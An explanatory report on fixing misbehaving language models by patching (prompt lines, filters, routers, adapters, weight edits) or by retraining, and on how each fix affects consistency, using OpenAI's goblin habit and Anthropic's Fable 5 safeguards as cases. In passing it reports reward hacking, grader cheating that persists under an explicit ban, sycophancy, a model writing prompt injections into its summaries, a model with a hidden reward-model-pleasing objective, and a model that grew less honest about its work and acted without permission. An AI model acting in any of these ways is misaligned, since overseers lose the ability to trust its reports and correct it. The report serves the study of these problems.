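# Patching an AI model or retraining it: how each way of fixing misbehaviour affects the coherence of the whole

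## Patches, retraining and what coherence means

A company runs a chat assistant that answers most health questions well but often misses dangerous combinations of medicines. The company can add a line to the assistant's instructions, add a separate checking program, alter a small part of the model, or retrain the model. Any of these might fix the problem, but each affects the rest of the assistant's behaviour differently.

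AI developers often have to choose between patching a model and retraining it, because some faults turn up after release and need fixing before the next version. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts major model releases at once or twice a year. A *patch* is a part or small change that a developer adds to a finished model to fix a specific misbehaviour, leaving most or all of the model as it was. *Retraining* changes the model through further or repeated training on broad data. The two differ in speed and cost, but it is harder to determine how they affect coherence, which is whether the system, after one fix or after thirty, still behaves as if it had a single set of aims that somebody could write down.

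### How a model is built and how it answers

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Training adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes mistakes.

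Training has two main stages. In *pretraining* the model works through an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it yields something that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, partly by showing it example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Fine-tuning* is the general word for training an already trained model further. (Many writers call the product of pretraining a "base model". Here the term means the model as it stood before somebody patched it.)

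Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and every user gets the same ones. When a message arrives, the surrounding software places it after a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the user usually does not see. The software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Dozens of layers then transform these lists in turn, each using its own weights. The intermediate results, called *activations*, are new for every request. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete.

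A fix can act at four points along this path. Before the input reaches the model, the developer can add an instruction to the system prompt, block the request with a filter, or have a router send it to a different model. During the computation, a steering vector shifts the activations in a chosen direction. Adapters, weight edits and further training act on the weights, so they change the calculation for all later requests. After the model produces an answer, a second filter can check it and block it.

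The simplest of these fixes is in everyday use. In April 2026, the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, contained a line that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the line in full. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company added the line because the new model had already started training when staff found the cause of the goblin habit.

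Filters and routers change the system and leave the model unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Users interact only with the system, so a filter may hide a fault in the model from them, and the fault may reappear when they reach the same model by another route.

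*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the fixes that act on the model by treating its possible behaviour as a landscape and each answer as a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes where the path starts, and steering deflects the path on its way. The paper recommends changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, steering when it should be conditional or temporary, and prompting for quick trials. This advice is based on a reading of earlier studies, not on new experiments, and the paper calls its ratings of the methods indicative.

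### The fixes compared

How long a fix takes depends heavily on the size of the model, and few developers publish times. Arif and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model with about 7 billion weights. They trained a learned prefix (a short sequence of trained vectors that goes before the user's text and doesn't correspond to actual words) in 1.7 hours, and adapters for the same job in 2.0 to 2.3 hours. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining took about 47 of those days. Post-training took about 9, because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The 56 days don't include the research that produced the training recipe.

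The largest models take even longer to train. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the training time of frontier systems has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

Times in the table without a source are order-of-magnitude estimates. They don't include testing, and testing a one-line instruction can easily take longer than writing it.

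| Fix | What it changes | Can it come out on its own? | Rough time to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | The text in front of the user's message | Yes, by deleting the line | Minutes to hours |
| Filter | Which requests reach the model, or which answers reach the user | Yes, by switching it off | Hours for simple rules, days to weeks for a trained classifier |
| Router | Which model answers | Yes, if the original model can take the traffic back | Days, if the fallback model already exists |
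| Steering vector | Activations, while the model runs | Yes, at once; its strength is also adjustable | Minutes to hours |
| Learned prefix | Trained vectors in front of the input; no weights | Yes | 1.7 hours on a 7-billion-weight model (Arif and colleagues) |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights beside the frozen ones | Yes, unless the developer has merged it into the model | 2.0 to 2.3 hours on the same model (Arif and colleagues) |
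| Weight edit | A few of the existing weight matrices | Yes, by subtracting the stored change, if no later training has built on it | Minutes to hours; a calculation, with no long training run |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Potentially every weight, from a small data set on one subject | Only by going back to saved weights | Hours to days |
| New post-training | Potentially every weight, from broad data | Only by going back to the previous version | About 9 days for 32 billion weights (Ettinger and colleagues); often weeks |
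| Training from scratch | Everything | No; the result is a different model | About 56 days for 32 billion weights (Ettinger and colleagues); months at the frontier |

The column on removal refers to taking out one correction while keeping the others. A patch allows this when it works as intended. A developer who keeps copies of the weights can also reverse any fix by going back to an earlier version, but that discards any other improvements made since then.

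### Where patching ends and retraining begins

The fixes in the table range from deleting one sentence to building a wholly new model, with no natural gap to divide them. Whether a fix changes the weights is a poor dividing line. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a weight edit for models that write code. On the larger models tested, the edit altered between 0.22 and 0.52 percent of the units in the feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in these models. Although it changes the weights, such an edit has far more in common with a prompt instruction than with a new round of post-training.

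Retraining can look much like patching. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an industrial team improved the programming ability of a model already in service. "Brownfield" is the builders' term for a site with something already on it. The team had a fixed data budget, with roughly 650,000 examples set aside for code, and replaced some of the weaker material with an equal volume of new examples. There were 9,697 of these, about 1.5 percent of the code share. The new model could ship only if it improved on two programming benchmarks and lost no more than one point on two sets of mathematics problems. Rajbahadur and colleagues call the batch of new examples a patch, which is a fair description of the data, but the training run covers a broad mixture and can change every weight in the model.

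This report therefore distinguishes retraining from patching mainly by the breadth of the training data. Further training on a broad mixture counts as retraining, even if only a small part of the mixture is new. Adding a part to the model, or making a small change aimed at one misbehaviour, counts as patching. Narrow fine-tuning of all the weights doesn't fit neatly into either category. It has the purpose and small data set of a patch, but nothing in the method confines the change to the subject of the examples. It is best to keep calling it narrow fine-tuning, since results about it transfer poorly to both patching and retraining, and vice versa.

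### Three meanings of coherence

Researchers use "coherence" for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The least demanding sense of coherence is *fluency*. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers often call a response coherent when it is intelligible and free of obvious confusion, usually with another language model as the judge. Fluency matters when a heavy-handed patch garbles the text, but it reveals very little about the system as a whole, since a model can write fluent paragraphs that contradict what it wrote an hour earlier.

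Coherence can also mean *consistency*, or behaving the same way in equivalent situations. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, says that their behaviour should not depend on a request's phrasing or length, or on irrelevant facts about the user's background. It often does. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models frequently answer a question correctly and then fail on a rewording with the same meaning. In many cases they also fail on the original and answer the rewording correctly, which suggests that the model had the knowledge and that the wording determined whether it gave the right answer.

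The problem is worse in some settings than in others. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models made decisions about clinical cases after researchers had reworded the ethically important phrases. The models departed from their usual decision in under 9 percent of trials, compared with 3 percent when they saw the identical case again, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers reversed the ethical content, the decisions changed sharply, as they should. A model that gave the same answer whatever the case contained would be useless, so judging coherence depends on which situations count as equivalent.

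The simplest test of coherence is to ask a model the same question repeatedly, word for word. Graham and colleagues asked the model GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times and got the same position every time. They then asked a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure computer code, and its answers described five incompatible identities. They counted two answers as incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. This is a good criterion because it allows harmless variation. A perfectly consistent agent may still answer differently when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options.

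The most demanding property is having *describable aims*, which means that one short, stable description of what the system is trying to do fits its behaviour across many situations. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to examine whether AI failures come from steady pursuit of a wrong goal or from actions that serve no goal at all. Coherence of this kind is not good in itself. A model that reliably pursues a bad aim is more coherent than one that fails at random, and possibly more dangerous, though also easier to predict.

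From here on, coherence means consistency and describable aims, not fluency. If a system treats equivalent requests differently, no short description can fit it, because the description would have to list the wordings. But consistency alone is not enough. Suppose the company with the medicines problem installs a filter that blocks every question about combining drugs, however the user phrases it. The system is now perfectly consistent on the subject, but its description needs an exception, because it helps with health questions other than these. One exception makes little difference. With thirty of them, some in filters, some in the prompt and some in a router that passes requests to an older model that behaves differently, the description becomes long and hard to follow.

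Retraining does not necessarily give a simpler result. The retrained model might learn something general, such as warning people about serious dangers, or it might learn thirty exceptions and store them in its weights, where they are harder to see. The only way to tell which it learned is to look at how it behaves.

### Two expectations to test

Engineers choosing between patching and retraining tend to expect that patches are contained and reversible but pile up, and that retraining integrates a fix but can change everything else the model does. Both expectations are older than today's language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gave an early account of each.

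Sculley and colleagues call a pile-up of corrections a *correction cascade*. A team that needs an existing model for a slightly different task trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Later it adds a third on top of the second. Each correction is fitted to the errors of the model beneath it, so if somebody improves the bottom model, the corrections above no longer match its errors and the whole system can get worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They suggest either training the original model to include the correction or doing the extra work of building a separate model.

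However, another principle in the same paper, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", applies to teaching the original model. A learned system mixes its input signals, so changing one can alter the importance of all the others. Changing the training data or the learning settings can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues were writing from experience with much simpler prediction systems. Their account is a reason to look for these effects in language models, but it cannot establish how large they are.

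The expectation about patches combines separate claims, any of which could be wrong on its own. For some methods, it already looks doubtful that a patch affects only the behaviour it targets. *PatchBench* (2026) finds that activation-level fixes which strongly suppress a harmful request and its close variants often make the model refuse similar harmless requests. A patch is reversible only while nothing else depends on it. If the company tunes a new filter to the outputs of an already patched model, removing the first patch leaves the filter tuned to a system that no longer exists. Whether patches do harm as they accumulate depends on their *interference*, the amount by which the joint effect of two patches differs from the sum of their separate effects.

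The hope with retraining is that a model that learns which medicines clash will also use that knowledge when a user asks for help packing for a long trip, a case a filter's designer would probably never think of. The worry is that unwanted behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI rewarded a playful style under only one personality setting, but a verbal habit that came with it also became more common outside that setting. *FORGE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a whole model to reduce bias lowered the bias but caused the model's language ability to collapse. That experiment used at most 42 training examples, so it is a warning about narrow fine-tuning but little evidence about retraining on broad data.

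Rajbahadur and colleagues, who did use broad data, warn that a local change to the training mixture can destabilise unrelated behaviour, though their mathematics scores stayed within the permitted one-point margin. So retraining can change everything else, but a team that checks for specific losses can sometimes prevent them. Losses that nobody thought to check for are harder to rule out. Finding them takes a *held-out audit*, which tests behaviour in situations unlike the ones that shaped the fix. Patched models need this audit as much as retrained ones do.

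## Finding out whether a misbehaviour is local

The right fix depends on how far the fault extends. A *local fault* occurs in one recognisable set of situations, and correcting it there removes it. A *symptom* is the visible part of something broader that the model has learned, so suppressing it in one place leaves the rest. For example, a health assistant that misses dangerous combinations of medicines may lack facts about those drugs, or its training may have taught it to avoid giving unwelcome news. In the second case, it is probably also too lenient about bad business plans and weak essays. A transcript of the failure could look the same in both cases.

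A developer can try to tell which it is in five steps:

1. Measure how often the behaviour occurs, by product, system prompt and group of users.
2. Compare outputs that show it with outputs on the same task that don't.
3. Test for it outside the condition where it first turned up.
4. Trace it to the training data or the reward that produced it.
5. Decide whether it is a local fault or a symptom.

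In its investigation of the goblin habit, published in April 2026, OpenAI did nearly all of this on a product with a huge number of users. The fault was trivial, but the method would be the same for a serious one.

### Measuring how often it happens

Complaints are a good reason to count how often a misbehaviour occurs, but they can't replace the count. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 estimated that ChatGPT used "goblin" or "gremlin" in over half of conversations, and gave examples such as "legal goblins". That may have been true for this user, but people keep noticing an odd word once they have spotted it, and those who never see it don't start threads about it.

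OpenAI investigated GPT-5.1's verbal tics after launching the model in November 2025, because users had complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. This did not seem alarming at the time, because "goblin" was still rare at 2.75 times its old level. There was also no falling test score to point to a particular change in the model, as there is with many bugs.

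The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke down the goblin mentions by *personality*, a ChatGPT setting that alters the style of answers by changing the system prompt. The prompt for the Nerdy personality began by describing the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions.

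Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its share of the mentions was about 26.7 times its share of the responses. For all other responses, the same ratio was 33.3 / 97.5, or about 0.34. The first ratio is about 78 times the second. So if each response that used the word used it once, a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to contain it. If Nerdy responses tended to repeat the word, the true figure is lower.

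The Nerdy personality's prompt brought the goblin habit out very strongly, but the habit didn't depend on it, so switching Nerdy off would not have been a complete fix. A third of the mentions came from conversations that didn't use Nerdy. That share alone doesn't settle the matter, because some of those mentions were surely legitimate, since people do ask about folklore and fantasy games. But the word had also become more common outside Nerdy. According to a chart that OpenAI published, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881 percent under Nerdy, 737 percent under the Quirky personality and 265 percent under Friendly. If the fault had belonged only to Nerdy, the rates under the other personalities would have stayed roughly the same.

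Frequency is also a bad guide to importance. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model had to summarise its progress during long tasks so that a later instance could carry on. In 27 cases during training, it in effect wrote prompt injections into the summaries, meaning text that smuggles instructions into what a model reads. Those 27 cases are probably a tiny fraction of the outputs in a training run, but they deserve a more thorough diagnosis than a habit of mentioning goblins, however frequent.

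### Comparing outputs on the same task

Usage figures combine the effect of a prompt with the effect of who chooses it. For example, users who select a nerdy personality may well ask more questions about fantasy games. To separate the two effects, a developer has to hold the task fixed.

Reinforcement learning produces answers that can be compared, because the model attempts the same task many times. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the answers with those words higher. If the words had no effect on the score, one would expect a figure nearer half. The percentage doesn't measure the size of the advantage, but even a small one can matter when training applies it repeatedly.

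This comparison leaves some doubt about whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves. An answer with a goblin in it is probably also more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A stricter test would take one answer, replace the goblin with a plain phrase, and score both versions.

A rival explanation was that the model had picked up a fashion from the internet. OpenAI argued that a broad trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. Bogdanovici's *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* finds this argument reasonable but insufficient, since internet culture can supply the vocabulary in the first place. That seems right and is compatible with OpenAI's account, because the word had to come from somewhere before the reward made it more common. The reward matters more for choosing a fix because the company can change it.

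### Testing outside the original condition

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit of using creature words was confined to that prompt, the company tracked those words during training in samples with and without the prompt. Their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both.

"Relative" is important here. If mentions go from 1 in 100 answers to 10 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000 without it, both have grown tenfold, although the habit remains far more common with the prompt. A fault can therefore be heavily concentrated in one place and still be spreading everywhere. (In ChatGPT itself the growth was much less even, as the figures for Quirky and Friendly show, so the prompt in use clearly affects how much of the habit comes through.)

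Knowing in advance which habits will spread would be useful. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using two small open models. They fine-tuned 120 copies in all, each on answers showing one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins. Each copy was trained under one fixed system prompt and then tested under others. They measured *narrowness* as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts, so a high number means that the behaviour was mostly confined to the training prompt.

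How far the goblin habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When one of the models, Qwen3-4B, learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 percent under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a *default persona*, the character that a model adopts without special instructions and that also influences how it plays other characters. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default therefore changes what all the characters share, while training under a prompt for a very different character changes mostly that character.

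Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by running web text through each model before fine-tuning and measuring how far each prompt moved the activations from their default pattern. The further a prompt moved them, the narrower the habit learned in fine-tuning tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations are strong enough to help decide which training conditions to check first, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using the distance to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

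One of the training prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Goblin mentions trained under that line were mostly confined to it, with a narrowness of 61.9 percentage points. This complicates any simple explanation of why OpenAI's goblin mentions spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

Training history is a possible answer. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under a character prompt. Averaged over three such prompts, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that fall is unsurprising, because after the first round the model already mentioned goblins in 46.4 percent of answers under the other prompts. But the second round raised this to 68.0 percent, even though it used only the character prompt. Without the first round, the same character training produced goblins in only 0.4 percent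 of answers under the other prompts. Once the model had some of the habit by default, training it in one character strengthened it in the others too. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, whose models had been mentioning goblins more often since at least GPT-5.1. This is only a hypothesis, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning and a longer prompt on much larger models.

The spread also depends on the behaviour. Under the same Nerdy line, narrowness was 26.0 points for sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem) and 18.5 for reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones). Even if a developer finds that a verbal tic has stayed under one prompt, more serious behaviour learned under that prompt may have spread.

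An especially useful test is to forbid the behaviour in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could cheat. The model cheated in 49.8 percent of answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that told it not to. The fault was therefore not local to the training prompt, even though the researchers had trained the model under only that prompt.

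### Tracing the cause

It matters how a habit spread, as well as whether it did, because a fix has to cut off the route. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured a playful style and some high-scoring answers happened to mention creatures, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then reused model-generated answers as examples in post-training, which made the model still more likely to mention creatures.

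When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. So the fault was already broader than the words people had complained about. It also no longer depended on its original cause, because the model would have kept learning the habit from the examples even if OpenAI had deleted the Nerdy reward at that point.

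The evidence for the loop is good but circumstantial. The goblins in the training data show that the data could have spread the habit, but not how much of the spread it caused. Measuring that directly means training again with one ingredient changed, which is expensive and usually impossible for outsiders. Outsiders can do this with Olmo, a family of models whose training process is fully open. Its developer, Ai2, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire changed single components of that process and compared the results with the official versions. Goodfire also developed a method for predicting which behaviours a set of preference data (pairs of answers marked as better and worse) will strengthen or suppress. Such a method might reveal a habit like the goblins before training rather than three models later.

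Developers can also look for evidence inside the model if they have kept the weights from before the training that caused the fault. Zhao and colleagues ran their fine-tuned models while replacing some activations with those of the original model. Where the goblin habit was narrow, restoring the original activations at the system prompt removed much of it. In the model with the broad habit, that did little, but restoring the activations at the short, fixed text that precedes every answer worked. They found the same general pattern for reward hacking. If the pattern holds in large models, it would give developers a fairly quick way to check whether a habit depends on a particular prompt or on something that every conversation shares.

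None of these methods helps much if investigators never suspect that several faults have one cause. Anthropic tested whether four teams could find such a cause. It had trained a model to do whatever the model believed reward models (the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning) would score highly, and did not tell the teams about this objective. Anthropic gave them the model and a representative part of its training data. After a period of open investigation, it also told them about one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had learned and asked them to explain its root cause. Three teams uncovered the hidden objective, using behavioural tests, searches of the training data and tools for reading the model's activations.

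A company that learned of these behaviours one at a time from customer complaints could easily have ended up with 52 patches. Those wouldn't have been enough. The model also did things that its training had never rewarded, because it believed graders liked them.

### How OpenAI fixed the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the training reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5, already in training by then, launched without a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. This is probably the clearest evidence in the case that the fault was not local, because the next model had it even without the personality in which it arose.

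For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI fell back on a patch, the instruction "Never talk about goblins". The instruction, as Willison (2026) reproduces it, makes an exception for creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The line appears twice in a set of instructions more than 3,500 words long, according to a report quoted on the technology site Slashdot, and the instructions for earlier models in the same file don't contain it. Because the habit was still in the weights, users who want the goblins back can start Codex without the instruction, using a command that OpenAI published.

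A patch was sensible here because the fault was harmless, the company understood the cause, and it had already changed the training for future models. The published goblin figures stop at GPT-5.5, so there is no public evidence on whether that change worked in later models. Filtering by word also catches only the words that somebody has thought of. If the reward scored a certain kind of whimsy highly, other tics may have got past the filter.

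The investigation also began with users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, but OpenAI's account explains only the creatures. The two might share a cause, such as a reward for playful or chummy answers, in which case the goblins were a symptom too. But nobody has a way to measure overfamiliarity that is as simple as counting mentions of goblins, which a computer can do in seconds.

### Deciding, and the cost of being wrong

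The table sets out the evidence that bears on the decision.

| Test | Suggests a local fault | Suggests a symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompts and products | The behaviour stays at its old level | It rises there too, even if it remains much rarer |
| An instruction not to do it | It stops | It continues, or returns when the wording changes |
| Related behaviours | Normal | Several have shifted in the same direction |
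| Cause | A missing fact, a faulty tool or one bad line in a prompt | A reward or a kind of data that affects many tasks |
| Removing the original condition | The behaviour disappears | It persists, or appears in the next model |

The first row needs the most care, because developers can only test the prompts and situations they think of. A clean result on ten variations of the original request is weak evidence if all ten are about medicines. A better test for the health assistant is whether it also withholds unwelcome news about money or schoolwork. In the second row, a behaviour's survival under an explicit ban is strong evidence of a symptom, but its disappearance is weaker evidence that the problem is local, because the habit may still be in the weights, as the goblins were.

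Some faults are broad from the start. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release because it had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Neither fault is confined to a subject or a personality that a company could switch off. Pearl adds that the model had reportedly become less lazy. The changes may be linked, since a model that learns to finish more of its work might also learn to ask fewer questions, but showing this would take the kind of comparison described above.

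Mistaking a symptom for a local fault is dangerous mainly because the patch appears to work. Complaints stop and the relevant test improves, but the broader tendency remains and is harder to detect. Anthropic has found that even training can hide a tendency in this way when the training cases resemble the test too closely. The tendency may also be far worse than the symptom, as when fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The patch may not even suppress the symptom completely. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept every harmful request, adding a system prompt that told it to refuse them reduced acceptance to 26.2 percent, compared with zero in the original model.

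The opposite mistake is to retrain a model when the fault is local. If the health assistant merely lacks facts about a few drugs, preparing a new round of post-training leaves users exposed for weeks to a fault that a filter or a reference table could have dealt with in days. Retraining can also damage behaviour that was fine. An assistant trained to deliver more unwelcome news may start adding warnings to its answers to harmless questions.

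When lives or large sums are at stake and the diagnosis is unclear, it is usually sensible to patch the model at once and keep investigating. This only works if the developer keeps testing the model with the patch switched off, because the patch removes the outputs that would show whether the diagnosis was right.

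## Correcting from outside the model with prompts, filters and routers

Prompt instructions, filters and routers are the fastest patches, and they don't change the model's weights. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a good case for studying them because it uses all three and Anthropic has published a lot about how they performed.

### Adding an instruction

The model processes a line in the system prompt the same way as any other text, so the line influences the activations for all the text that follows. Because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, the line makes the requested behaviour more likely, but does not guarantee it. The line is also present in every conversation, including unrelated ones.

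Instructions work best when the fault is a missing or outdated fact. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, notes that the model may still recommend an eating disorder helpline that has closed. Anthropic therefore uses the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, to direct users to a helpline that still exists. Companies that build products on the model through its API (the interface for other software) don't get that prompt, so the model may still refer their users to the closed one.

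Conversations about suicide and self-harm are a harder test. Anthropic had a simulated user talk to each model over several turns and measured the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. In the table, Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Mythos Preview is its predecessor.

| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
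| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not on claude.ai |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not on claude.ai |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

The margins of error are wide enough that the drop from Mythos Preview could be chance. Anthropic's policy experts provided better evidence that the new model had got worse, because they read the conversations and judged it slightly weaker overall. The improvement with the prompt is much too large to be chance. However, the table compares the whole claude.ai prompt with no prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lines Anthropic added for this problem.

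Those lines corrected some behaviours more than others. The experts had found that the model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute, and more often gave users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned. After the update it did both less. The model also sometimes endorsed a user's avoidance of professional help, which the update only partly corrected, and sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope, which the update changed less. Anthropic says it is working on the regressions in training for future models. Changing the prompt first and then the training seems right, because a behaviour that persists despite an explicit instruction may well be a symptom of another problem, perhaps a tendency to agree with users.

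The prompt also slightly increased unwarranted refusals. On requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent without a system prompt and 0.49 percent, or about 1 in 200, with the claude.ai prompt. This is a small drawback compared with the improvement on self-harm, if that improvement is real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, doubts that it is, arguing that the best answer breaks Anthropic's self-harm policy at least 5 percent of the time and that a score of 96 percent is therefore too high. The score measures how well the model follows the policy but not whether the policy helps people.

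### Filters and their thresholds

Most filters are classifiers, which score a request or an answer by how likely it is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the software blocks or flags whatever scores above it. An output filter can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent question. If a user of the health assistant asks what to pack for a long trip, an input filter will probably pass the question, but an output filter could flag the answer if the packing list includes two medicines that are unsafe to take together.

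When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. This filter classifies about 99 percent of all requests correctly. Out of a million requests, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of the requests it flags are harmful.

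Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the other rows show what it might do with a higher or lower threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,000 | Harmful share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| Middle | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
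| Low | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 150 more harmful requests and flags 8,991 more harmless ones, about 60 for each extra harmful request caught. Going from middle to low catches only 40 more and flags another 39,960 harmless ones, or 999 for each. Inconveniencing 999 students to stop one more attempt may be justified if the filter is there to stop people making biological weapons, but it clearly isn't if the filter is there to stop rude jokes.

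A second filter, applied only to what the first one flags, can remove most of the false alarms. Of the 10,940 requests flagged at the middle threshold, about 87 in 1,000 are harmful, a much higher share than among all requests. If the second filter has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it flags about 902 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. About 90 percent of the requests it flags are then harmful, while the share of all harmful requests caught falls only from 95 to 90 percent. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same requests, so the actual gain is smaller.

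Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard has two stages. A *probe*, a classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Both results determine whether the conversation is blocked. A probe can take little compute to run because it reuses numbers the model has already calculated, but this also means it is built for one model. When Anthropic wanted outsiders to test similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, it kept the language-model classifier but trained a new probe. So although a probe doesn't change the model's weights, a developer who retrains the model will probably have to rebuild the probe. This is a mild case of the dependence between corrections that Sculley and colleagues warned about.

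### Sending flagged requests to another model

A developer can refuse the requests that a filter flags or have a router pass them to a fallback model. For Fable 5, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time.

A false alarm does much less harm with fallback, so the developer can set a lower threshold. At the middle threshold in the example, the filter flags about 10.5 harmless requests for every harmful one. Giving slightly weaker answers to that many harmless requests may be acceptable even if refusing them is not. Anthropic makes essentially this argument, calling an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

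The fallback model still receives the harmful requests, so it needs its own safeguards. Routing only limits the damage to what that model can do, which makes sense when the danger comes from the main model's greater ability. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, its classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Releasing Fable therefore gave ordinary users hardly any new ability to attack computers. But routing doesn't help if the health assistant's fallback is an older model that misses the same dangerous combinations of medicines.

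### Why developers correct from outside

Filters and routers leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, which is the best argument for using them. When a filter doesn't flag a request, the same weights process the same text, so developers don't need to check those answers for unintended changes as they would after further training. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent and Fable 5, with all its safeguards running, scored 80 percent. A prompt instruction lacks this advantage because it changes the input to every conversation.

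Developers can also remove filters one at a time. Anthropic released one set of weights as Fable 5 for the general public and as Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend important software. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity filter but without the biology and chemistry filters. To do the same by retraining, it would have had to train several models and run a full round of tests on each.

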